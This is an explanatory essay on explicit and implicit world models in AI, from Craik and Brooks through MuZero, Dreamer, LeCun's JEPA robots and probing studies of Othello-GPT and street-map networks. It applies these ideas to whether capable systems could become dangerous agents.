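# Explicit and implicit world models in arguments about AI risk

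## What a world model is and why risk arguments depend on it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything in or attached to a system that represents the state of its environment, how that state changes, or both. Examples include a chess program's record of the board and a physics simulator connected to a robot arm. The concept matters to debates about AI risk because a system that can predict the results of its actions can work around obstacles to its goal, and some people think language models, the networks behind chatbots, lack that ability entirely.

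Whether they are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers apply it to models of physical dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and even a system that only selects actions can be interpreted as having a world model. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026), the term traditionally meant an explicit world model, a separate component that designers build to predict future states and can locate and query. More recently, researchers have extended it to implicit world models, meaning information about the environment's state or dynamics that a network learns in training and that is spread through the network rather than held in a separate component.

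### Craik's small-scale models and Brooks's reply

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works by imitating the processes it is about. A thinker translates an external process into symbols, infers further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. This is how an engineer can work out whether a bridge will hold a train before building it. The model must have the same "relation-structure" as the thing it models, by which Craik meant that it works the same way in the respects that matter, but it need not look the same. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of different frequencies into a curve that follows the water level.

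Craik wrote that an organism with such a model of reality and of its own possible actions in its head could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them", and react to situations before they arose. This description combines the abilities to represent the world, predict it, compare options and act on the comparison. The tide predictor has only some of these abilities. It forecasts the tide but has no options to compare or choose between.

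Early AI researchers built robots that used explicit models of the world. Shakey, a mobile robot that a group at the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s and early 1970s, had a camera, a computer that turned the pictures into logical descriptions of the room, and a program that used those descriptions to plan a sequence of actions. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought Shakey's success had misled the field. He argued in 1991 that the robot worked because its builders had emptied the rooms, painted the blocks and arranged the lighting to suit the camera. He proposed instead that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that keeps consulting its sensors doesn't need an internal copy that it must keep accurate. Work on road-following vehicles in the 1980s gave him some evidence. Engineers on an American military project tried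 to make a vehicle follow a road by building a three-dimensional model of the surface ahead and planning a path along it, but they could not recover accurate models from the images. Two teams then got vehicles to drive by finding the road in the camera picture and steering to stay on it.

Brooks's control scheme let robots keep internal records, although critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all, as he noted in a passage that the historical study *Intelligence without Representation* reproduces. In his examples, a sensor can supply the relevant fact again a moment later, so they are less informative about actions whose results take a month to arrive.

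Neural networks revived the idea of a world model. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, prominent researchers saw language models do things that nobody had trained them to do, such as playing the board game Othello, and concluded that a small-scale model of Craik's kind must be somewhere inside them. Brooks and his opponents had disagreed about whether engineers should build a world model, but the newer dispute is about whether training has already produced one and how to tell.

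### States, transitions, policies and planners

Four terms help clarify the dispute. A state representation is an internal record of the environment's current state, with no prediction of what follows. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state s′ given the current state s and action a, written p(s′ | s, a). A policy maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of observations and actions. A planner is a procedure that compares the predicted outcomes of several possible actions before the system chooses one.

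A transition model approximates what would happen, and a planner queries it to pick actions that serve an objective. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) therefore calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative. Engineers can use different planners with the same model, or no planner at all, as in video generators. Treating the two as one hides the source of a failure, since a system may go wrong because it predicts badly or because it predicts well but serves a bad objective.

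Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a numerical reward, can be done with or without a transition model. A model-based learner has or builds such a model and uses it to try out actions in simulation. A model-free learner adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how much reward each action will bring, from real experience alone. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* compares the two in a maze with 47 positions. An agent that learned only from real moves took about 25 runs to reach near-optimal behaviour. An agent that added five simulated moves after each real one took about five runs, and one that added fifty took three. The model made learning faster, but all the agents ended up with about equally good routes, so an observer who saw only those final routes could not have told which agents had used a model.

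### Holding, using and planning

Arguments about world models often conflate three questions: whether a system holds information about its environment, whether that information affects its behaviour, and whether the system compares predicted outcomes before acting. Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the next.

To find out whether a network has a world model, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact about the environment from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the activations that seem to represent the fact and check whether the output changes to match.

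*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* makes both conditions more exact with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner.

The 2025 paper treats the network as a function from camera images to motor commands. The network uses a world model if that function splits into a stage that turns the image into a simplified state, here the robot's place on a floor plan, and a stage that computes the motor command from that state alone. The definition also excludes trivial cases, in which the supposed model follows simply from the data or the task. A vacuum cleaner could meet this definition without forecasting anything, because its place on the floor plan determines its next movement and the definition does not require it to compare that movement with another.

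### Three robots in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts on square 1 of a corridor of six numbered squares and has to reach square 6. A vase stands on square 4. A step moves the robot forward one square and adds a penalty of 1, and a hop moves it forward two squares and adds 3. Landing on the vase breaks it and adds 100. The route with the lowest penalty is step, step, hop, step, which totals 6. Stepping the whole way would total 105.

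The search robot has a table of transitions, written by engineers, that lists the landing square and cost of each move from each square. Before the robot sets off, a planner adds up the cost of each route and picks the route with the lowest total. The network robot uses a neural network to choose each move from a camera image of the floor and the corridor ahead. Its makers trained it on thousands of crossings, always with the vase on square 4, and a probe can read from its activations which square it is on. The lookup robot has a sensor that reads the number on the floor and a short list of rules for stepping from squares 1, 2 and 5 and hopping from square 3. All of them cross at a cost of 6, and nobody watching could tell them apart.

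The list may itself be the result of planning, since a programmer could have run the search robot's planner in advance and written down the answers. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning as any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, so that run would count. But the planning would have ended before the lookup robot moved, and the robot itself doesn't compare anything.

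Now someone moves the vase to square 3. The lookup robot steps to square 2, steps onto the vase, and then hops over the empty square where the vase used to be.

The search robot does the same if its table is out of date. Once an engineer corrects the rows that end on squares 3 and 4, the next search returns step, hop, step, step, again at a cost of 6 and without any practice. Leaving the robot to correct its own table works less well. Suppose that after the first breakage it enters a vase on square 3 in every row that ends there, and someone puts a new vase on the same square. The table now has vases on both 3 and 4, because the robot hopped over square 4 and never registered that it was free. The old route and the right one both have a cost of 106 in that table, so a robot that settles ties in favour of the old route will keep breaking vases. Agents in the textbook chapter had a similar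 problem. After 3,000 moves the experimenters opened a shortcut in a maze, and two of the three agents never took it because their models didn't contain it. More planning only made them less likely to try that way. The agent that found the shortcut had a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time.

The probe result doesn't settle what the network robot would do. During training, the robot had a vase directly ahead exactly when it was on square 3, so a network that responded to either would have scored equally well. If it chooses its moves by the floor number, it breaks the vase, as the lookup robot does. If it responds to the sight of the vase, it hops from square 2 and crosses without breaking it. A robot whose list contained only "vase ahead: hop; otherwise: step" would do the same, which is a small example of Brooks's point. The network might also do something closer to trying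 out moves internally, and it would then cross without breaking the vase too.

A harder layout could help distinguish between these last possibilities. It would have vases on both squares 3 and 4, allow the robots to stay where they are, and penalize a broken vase more than a failure to arrive. A robot following the "vase ahead: hop" rule would hop from square 2 onto the vase on square 4, while a robot that compares outcomes would stop before the vases. If a network robot stopped, that would be some evidence that it looks ahead, but not proof, because a cruder rule might happen to stop it too.

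The probe is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems, because the floor number is in the camera image and activations that encode position may be little more than a copy of the input. Researchers could learn more from an intervention, such as overwriting the activations for square 1 with those for square 3 and checking whether the robot hops. If it does, the position record affects the move, but this wouldn't show whether the network predicts anything.

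Something like the moved vase example has happened to a real system. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets. A consistent street map would have let it route around the closures. The result is good evidence that this model had no coherent map, but weaker evidence about models trained differently.

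So far a more accurate model has meant fewer broken vases, but that depends on the costs. If the vase is back on square 4 and the table is corrected, but the penalty of 100 is removed, the search robot walks straight through, because the five steps cost 5 and the detour costs 6. Its table correctly predicts that the vase will break, but the breakage adds nothing to the cost of the route.

### What the risk might track

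Arguments about AI risk are mostly about large versions of that last case. The concern is dangerous agency, in which a capable system pursues goals in ways that cause serious harm its operators did not intend. The sceptical argument about language models is that a system can be a dangerous agent only if it can predict what its actions will lead to, which requires a world model. On this argument, language models cannot be dangerous agents because they have no world model.

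The conclusion follows only if "world model" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise is easiest to accept if the term covers anything in the system that produces predictions, whereas the claim about language models is easiest to accept if it covers only a separate component, which a language model on its own lacks. Anyone defending the argument has to choose one meaning and defend both premises under it.

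Risk may depend on whether a system has an explicit world-model module. If so, the search robot is the main concern, along with systems built on the architecture proposed by the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, which has a separate module for predicting future states. An inspector could learn a good deal about the risk from the design documents. If risk instead depends on latent predictive structure, an inspector might learn almost nothing from those documents. The network robot could then be as worrying as the search robot or as harmless as the list, depending on what structure training produced in its activations.

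The remaining candidate is behavioural competence, meaning how reliably a system reaches goals across tasks and conditions, whatever produces the behaviour. This is the natural measure for language-model agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools so that their outputs become actions. An inspector who took this view would move the vase, block a square, change the goal, and count how often each robot still got to the end of the corridor, without needing to open any of them.

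## World models built as separate modules

Engineers usually build an explicit world model so that a system can plan. The system encodes its latest observation as a state and proposes several sequences of actions. For each sequence, the transition model predicts the states that would follow, and a scoring rule scores them. The system carries out the first action of the best-scoring sequence, takes a new observation and starts again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control, and *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) traces the use of such forward models to the 1950s.

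In symbols, the planner solves

best sequence = arg min over (a₁, …, aₙ) of C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where s₀ = Enc(x) and sₜ = Pred(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).

Here x is the observation, Enc the encoder, Pred the transition model and C the cost of a state. The horizon n is the number of actions the planner looks ahead, and "arg min" returns the action sequence with the lowest total cost.

In the corridor, where C would also depend on the move, a robot with two possible moves and a horizon of five has only 32 possible sequences, and a computer can score them all. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so its planner has to search without trying every sequence. If the cost changes smoothly with the actions, the planner can calculate which small adjustments to them would lower it. It can also use the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost and samples again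 near them.

The search robot planned its whole route before setting off. A robot running the full loop would take one step, look again and plan again. If someone moved the vase during the crossing, the robot could still hop over it, as long as its encoder registered the new position. A robot with a planning horizon of five seconds would not account for draining its battery over the next ten minutes, so designers often add a learned estimate of the costs that will follow the last predicted state.

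### What MuZero and Dreamer predict

Engineers have a lot of freedom in what they train the transition model to predict. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play board games and Atari games without access to a simulator of their rules. As Oh describes it, an encoder turns recent observations into an abstract state. A transition model takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. A third function estimates how promising each move is in a given state and how much reward will follow from that state.

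MuZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current state and concentrates on the branches that look best. It then usually plays the move that the search tried most often.

DeepMind trained the three functions together on stored games. The transition model starts from a real position and runs forward through the actions that MuZero played. Training then reduces the errors in the predicted reward, value (long-run return) and policy (preferences among moves), using the move preferences produced by the search as the target for the policy. Training never compares a predicted state with the next screen, so the state only needs to contain information that helps predict these three quantities. If engineers trained such a system in the corridor with no penalty for broken vases, training would do little to make its states record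 whether the vase was whole. An engineer who queried the model could then learn a route's expected score without learning whether the route would break the vase.

Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents, has a model that predicts observations, rewards and whether the episode will continue. The model makes two estimates of the current state, one using the latest observation and one using only the history. Training makes the two estimates more alike, so the model can continue estimating states without new observations and generate simulated experience. Dreamer trains its policy, called the actor, on these simulated sequences, with the help of a critic that estimates long-run reward. According to Oh, a single configuration of the model has handled on the order of hundreds of tasks.

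After training, Dreamer's actor computes each action directly from the current state, without comparing possible futures. Dreamer still uses part of its world model to act, because the model's encoder and memory supply that state, but it no longer needs the part that predicts the next state.

If the world changed and an engineer corrected only the next-state predictor, without training the actor further, Dreamer would keep choosing actions as before. A system that searches using the corrected predictor could change its moves at once. MuZero has this flexibility, but it has to run many simulations before every move, and errors in its model can still lead the search to poor moves over long horizons.

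### LeCun's architecture

LeCun's 2022 paper proposes an agent that could act either by searching through predictions or by applying a policy directly. His starting point is that an adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours, while automated systems need huge numbers of trials. People don't have to skid off the road to find out that they are taking a bend too fast, which he attributes to a world model learned mostly by observation.

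The architecture has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts the states that a sequence of actions could lead to. The cost module scores states, the actor proposes actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task. LeCun wants a single world model that the configurator can set up for each task, so that knowledge from one task is available in the next.

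The cost module determines what the agent tries to achieve. It has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a learned part, the critic:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost terms ICᵢ. These could penalize low energy reserves or excessive force on a limb, and LeCun thinks they could also make human pain unpleasant to the agent. The critic's terms TCⱼ predict future intrinsic costs. To train the critic, the system retrieves a past state from memory along with the intrinsic cost that followed, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state.

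LeCun argues that learning must never alter the intrinsic terms, because the agent's behaviour could otherwise drift in a bad direction. But the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, so the total the agent minimizes can change from task to task even if every intrinsic term stays fixed. The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that these costs are mathematically equivalent to rewards in reinforcement learning. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, nevertheless see a practical difference, because the agent has its own cost function and can compute the cost of a state it has only predicted, whereas a conventional learner must act to find out its reward.

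LeCun calls direct action Mode-1. The policy A computes an action from the current state, a = A(s), without using the world model or the cost module. The agent may still run the world model one step forward and compare the prediction with what happens, to correct the model. An observer might therefore see activity in the world model that had no effect on the action. In Mode-2, the planning loop, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, the cost module adds up their costs, and the actor revises the sequence until the total is low.

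Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so LeCun proposes a way to turn plans into something like habits. The agent first plans in Mode-2 and finds low-cost actions â₁, …, âₙ. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce the difference D(âₜ, A(sₜ₋₁)) between each planned action and the one the policy would choose in the same state. Afterwards the policy can produce roughly the same action in one pass. An agent could run several such policies at once, and could also use one to produce the first draft of a new plan.

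The lookup robot in the corridor is an extreme example of a compiled policy, if its rules came from the search robot's planner. A compiled policy that takes in more of the scene might still avoid a vase that has been moved, but Mode-1 has no step that checks whether an action would hit it.

This architecture was a proposal, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) listed several details that researchers had yet to work out, including how to train the critic and the configurator. The world model has received more attention since then.

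### Predicting representations instead of pixels

If a robot's world model predicted the next camera image pixel by pixel, much of that work would be wasted, because no model can predict how every leaf on a tree will move and few decisions depend on it. Dawid and LeCun add that an image model trained to make a single prediction tends to produce a blurred average of the possible futures. A language model can avoid this problem by giving a probability to each word in its vocabulary, but a video has too many possible next frames to list.

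LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the future. One encoder turns the present observation x into a representation s(x), another turns a later observation y into s(y), and a predictor tries to compute the second representation from the first. The prediction error is

E = D(s(y), Pred(s(x), z)),

where D is a measure of distance and z is a latent variable, an extra input that stands for whatever the present does not settle. If x is a clip of a car approaching a fork in the road, z could stand for whether the car goes left or right. The encoders can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the trees beside the road.

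Reducing this error is too easy on its own. If both encoders returned the same numbers for every input, the predictor would always be right and the model would be useless, a failure that researchers call collapse. The training objective that LeCun proposes therefore has four parts:

- Make s(x) as informative as possible about x.
- Make s(y) as informative as possible about y.
- Make s(y) easy to predict from s(x).
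- Let z contain as little information as possible, since a predictor could otherwise copy the answer from it.

A robot's world model also needs the action as an input. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact objective of this kind, with no latent variable. In simplified notation, training minimizes the average of

‖Pred(Enc(o), a) − Enc(o′)‖² + λR(Enc),

where o is an observation, a the action that followed it and o′ the next observation. The squared term is the prediction error. R is a penalty that keeps the encoder from collapsing, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

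For longer plans, LeCun wants to stack several JEPAs, with the upper levels discarding more detail and predicting further ahead. An agent planning a commute could decide at the top level to catch a train, make reaching the station a subgoal for the level below, and continue down to individual muscle movements. He describes hierarchical planning as a difficult topic with few solutions, and most existing methods need people to define the intermediate actions in advance.

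### From V-JEPA 2 to RoboJEPA

Meta's researchers tested part of the design on real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained a predictor to fill in the representations of the missing parts. The videos had no record of anyone's actions, so the resulting model could not compare one action with another.

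The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video. It predicts the representation of the next frame from earlier frames, the arm's position and the action. They installed the system on Franka arms, a common research robot, in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. Given images of the goal, the system planned how to grasp objects, pick them up and place them elsewhere, without any reward or training for those tasks. The researchers also supplied subgoals, so people had done some of the planning in advance.

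The experiment tested perception, a learned world model and Mode-2 planning, but not a configurator or hard-wired drives. Planning was also slow. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, although planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

In October 2026 Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, presented a successor with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, with 15,022 hours of video, of which 6,692 hours include a record of the actions. At each step the planner searches for the actions that minimize

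‖ẑₙ(a₁, …, aₙ) − z(goal)‖₁,

the distance between the predicted representation after n actions and the representation of a goal image. A person supplies one image of the finished task and no subgoals. Since this cost applies only to the last predicted state, the planner has no reason to avoid damage along the way unless it would show in the final view.

On a real Franka arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. The researchers also ran π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions, and it succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of attempts at the same tasks. They warn against treating this as a direct comparison because the two models received their goals in different forms and π0.5 had extra training on data from the same type of robot. Those data contain few examples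 of the verb "lift", which may explain why π0.5 never succeeded at lifting. Still, π0.5 did better on the hardest task, so the results do not support the idea that an explicit world model always brings an advantage.

A transition model can predict well over short stretches and still be a poor basis for a longer plan. Zholus and colleagues found that larger models trained with more computation made smaller prediction errors and did better at simple reaching tasks. But when the researchers put a kitchen appliance between the arm and its target, smaller models often beat larger ones. They had trained the models to run on their own predictions for only two steps. When they repeated the last phase of training with ten-step predictions, success again rose with computation.

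Newer work has focused on speed. *Fast-JEPA* (November 2026) reports an average success rate of 73.8% on four benchmark tasks with about 13 milliseconds of planning, whereas the largest RoboJEPA model takes several seconds on multiple processors. The tasks are different, so the success rates are not comparable. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) saves time by training separate networks to propose action sequences, which the world model then evaluates. The world model still selects the sequence, but only from those the other networks propose.

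### Three tests of explicitness

Each of these systems has a component that engineers would call a world model, but an inspector would learn different things from each component. Three tests help to distinguish the systems.

The component should be *trained to predict*, meaning that it was trained, or written by a programmer, to produce output that matches what happens next. It should be *locatable*, so that engineers can point to it, give it a state and an action, and get a prediction. The system should *consult it when acting*, so that the system's choice depends on what the component predicts for different actions. Engineers can test this by removing the component from the finished system and seeing whether the system can still choose actions in the same way.

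| System | Trained to predict | Locatable | Consulted when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search robot in the corridor | Landing square and cost, written by engineers | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Yes | Yes, in a tree search |
| Dreamer | Observations, rewards and whether the episode continues | Yes | For the current state, but not for predictions |
| LeCun's agent in Mode-2 | Future representations | Yes | Yes |
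| LeCun's agent in Mode-1 | Future representations | Yes | No |
| V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA | Representation of the next frame | Yes | Yes |

Oh defines an explicit world model as a learned transition model that a user can query for future states, rewards or observations. This definition covers the first two tests. Oh treats the use of a model as a separate design choice and counts both MuZero and Dreamer as explicit, even though an engineer could delete Dreamer's next-state predictor after training without changing how Dreamer acts.

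That is a sensible way to classify designs. But the sceptical argument about language models depends on the claim that a dangerous agent must be able to predict the results of its actions, and an agent that never consults its predictor gets no foresight from it when it acts. Anyone who ties danger to explicit world models has to decide whether Dreamer's actor counts. If it does, the danger can come from planning that took place during training, and it matters less whether the deployed system contains a predictor. If it doesn't, LeCun's agent would count as dangerous in one mode but not in the other.

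Passing the other tests can also mean less than it seems to. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes evidence that leading video generators have a poor grasp of physics, and that the realism of their videos does not indicate how well they handle physics. Locating a predictor does not make its output readable either, because a JEPA returns numbers with no agreed meaning. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into video, but the decoder has to fill in some of the frames itself, so the video mixes the world model's predictions with the decoder's guesses.

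Recent robot designs make the component harder to separate from the rest. In the early system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that Oh describes, engineers trained the encoder, then the transition model, then a small controller, and froze each part before training the next. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* contrasts this older approach with world-action models, which learn future states and actions together. For a history h, action a and next observation o′, the joint probability is

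p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a).

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second is a model of the action's consequences. One network can learn both with shared weights, and some versions skip predicting future frames when they control a robot. An engineer can still query the predictor in such a network if it has its own output, but may be unable to remove it without damaging the policy.

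*LeWAM* (2026) describes a network of this type that can act directly or plan by sampling actions and evaluating them with its learned dynamics. An operator can choose whether it uses this world model. With planning turned on, the network succeeded in 89.7% of tasks involving a lot of physical contact and 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 28.6% and 10.9% for earlier JEPAs.

*ACG-WAM* (2026) goes furthest in separating training from use. During training, an auxiliary predictor takes the current view and the robot's next actions and forecasts geometric features of the scene at several later moments. Training on its errors adjusts the visual features the rest of the network relies on. The researchers remove the predictor before the robot runs. The resulting system succeeded in about 93% of trials on 50 simulated tasks and 85% on three tasks with a real robot. An engineer inspecting the deployed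 system would not find the predictor, although it helped shape the features that guide the robot's actions.

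## World models found inside trained networks

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and any world model it ends up with is a by-product. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, have therefore had to work out how to find a world model and tell it apart from a large collection of useful correlations. They have done much of this work on board games and street maps, where they know the true state after every move and can compare it with what they find in the network.

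### Othello-GPT

Much of this research follows an experiment with the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a list of the moves does not directly show who holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT network on such lists. It had a separate symbol for each of the 60 squares that players can fill, but no picture of the board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. It was trained to predict the next move, with no reward for winning. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from a much smaller set of championship games. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship version's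 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training data. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorized games.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only weight the activations and add them up, was wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer of the network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong about only 1.7% at the network's best layer. Most of that accuracy must have come from what the network learned in training, rather than from the probe working out the board from traces of the moves, because the same kind of probe was wrong about more than 25% of squares when the researchers applied it to an untrained network.

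To test whether the network used this record, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for a single square. They repeated the edit at later layers, which would otherwise have partly restored the original board. If the network relied on its record of the board, its predictions should now match the moves that were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average difference was 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average difference was 0.06. Those positions could not have appeared in training, so this result is the experiment's best evidence that the network computes legal moves from something like a board.

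The linear probes' failure depended on how the researchers had labelled the squares. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), showed that linear probes could read the board if discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a piece of information.

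Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the models' learned features were very similar. Because the researchers trained the models on Othello games, the result is better evidence of what such training can produce than of what a chatbot learns from ordinary text.

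### When a readable state counts as a world model

Three of the Othello-GPT researchers, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, later turned this method into a general definition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* starts with a world w, an observation function α that turns it into data, and the first part of a network, f₁, which turns the data into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

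g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

Here φ simplifies the world directly, as a floor plan simplifies a living room, and g is the probe. The equation requires that applying g to the activations gives the same result as applying φ to the world, to a good approximation. For Othello-GPT, φ(w) is the board position after the moves so far.

Both functions have to be simple, because a complicated enough g could do all the computation itself. Researchers decide in advance what counts as simple, and usually allow only linear functions or very small networks.

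Three more conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model has to be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of some geography, so a probe that finds the locations of cities in a language model may be reading something already present in the text statistics. The model also has to be *emergent*, meaning that nobody could read it just as easily from the output. If engineers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, finding a record of sentiment inside it would not be surprising.

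Finally, the world model should be *causal*, so that changing it changes the output accordingly. The paper's example is a network trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron didn't determine which letter came next, so it explained only one aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept such partial explanations and doubt that anyone will find a complete one in a system like ChatGPT. They also allow for local world models, which operate only on some inputs, and suspect that general-purpose systems have no other kind.

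Under this definition, a program can make perfect predictions without having a world model. For example, a tic-tac-toe program could look up every possible sequence of moves in a table and always return the correct next board. The paper describes it as unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Two orders of play that reach the same position have separate entries in the table, and nothing in the program connects them. The lookup robot in the corridor has the same limitation.

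The definition deliberately covers only the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work, so the robot vacuum cleaner could meet it without forecasting anything. Othello-GPT must somehow account for the discs that past moves flipped, or its record of the board would be out of date. But the probes and interventions did not test whether the model works out the board that would result from a move not yet made.

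### Left, right, above and behind

Researchers have looked for similar records in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They gave it short descriptions, such as one placing a cup above a table, and trained probes to read the relation between the objects from the model's activations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

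That result alone does not meet the "learned" condition, because a very simple function of the text could find the word "above" in the sentence. The more interesting claim is about geometry. If the model had something like a three-dimensional space inside it, the direction for "below" should be the reverse of the one for "above", and adding "above" to "right" should give "diagonally above and right".

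The evidence for this is mixed. In the last layer tested, the directions for "left" and "right" were within about 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but those for "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off, which made them almost unrelated. When the researchers kept only the few dimensions along which the relations varied most, the gap for "in front" and "behind" fell to 6 degrees. The average error for the sums also fell, from 67 degrees in the full space to 6 degrees in the reduced one. Some improvement is expected when an analysis discards the dimensions in which the vectors disagree. The reduced space describes a small part of the activations, and the model may or may not treat that part as a unit.

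Tehenan and colleagues therefore intervened by adding a direction from the reduced space to the activations and asking the model where the object was. They tested each direction in 100 cases. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind", an overall success rate of 74.3%.

The edits clearly affected the answers. But the researchers scored an answer by whether it contained the right word, and adding a direction for "left" might make the model more likely to say "left" without moving anything in an internal space. The evidence would be more convincing if the edit also changed the model's answers about a third object whose position depended on the first. The study covered only stationary objects, so it did not test whether the model can predict movement.

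### Legal turns on an impossible map

A system can get nearly every next step right without keeping any record of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is full, so on a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, ignoring all earlier moves, picks a legal move in more than 99% of board states. Two very different boards can have the same legal next moves, and the difference between them may matter only hundreds of moves later, when a column fills up on one of them.

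The researchers propose a stricter standard. For every sequence of moves s that leads to a state q, a network that has recovered the rules should satisfy

L_model(s) = L_world(q),

where L_model(s) is the set of continuations to which the network gives more than a negligible probability, and L_world(q) is the set that is legal from q. These continuations can be many moves long. A network whose next-step predictions were exactly right in every state would meet the standard, but the Connect 4 program shows that one with nearly perfect predictions can be nowhere near it.

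Two tests follow from this. In the compression test, researchers give the network two histories that end in the same state and check whether it allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories end in different states. If a continuation is legal from only one of those states, the network should allow it after the history that ends in that state and not after the other.

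Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and the streets between them. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. Nearly all its next turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But it passed the compression test in only 10% of cases. After two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, it usually allowed different continuations.

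Another network was trained on random walks through the city. The probe was right 99% of the time and the network did almost perfectly on the distinction test, but it passed the compression test for only half the states. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's own, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

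In the detour tests, which Quanta Magazine loosely described as blocking streets, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, with a fixed probability at each step. At a probability of 1%, the shortest-route network's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell below one in ten. The random-walk network still completed 97% of journeys when detours replaced half of its turns, so a network with an incoherent map can still handle disruption well.

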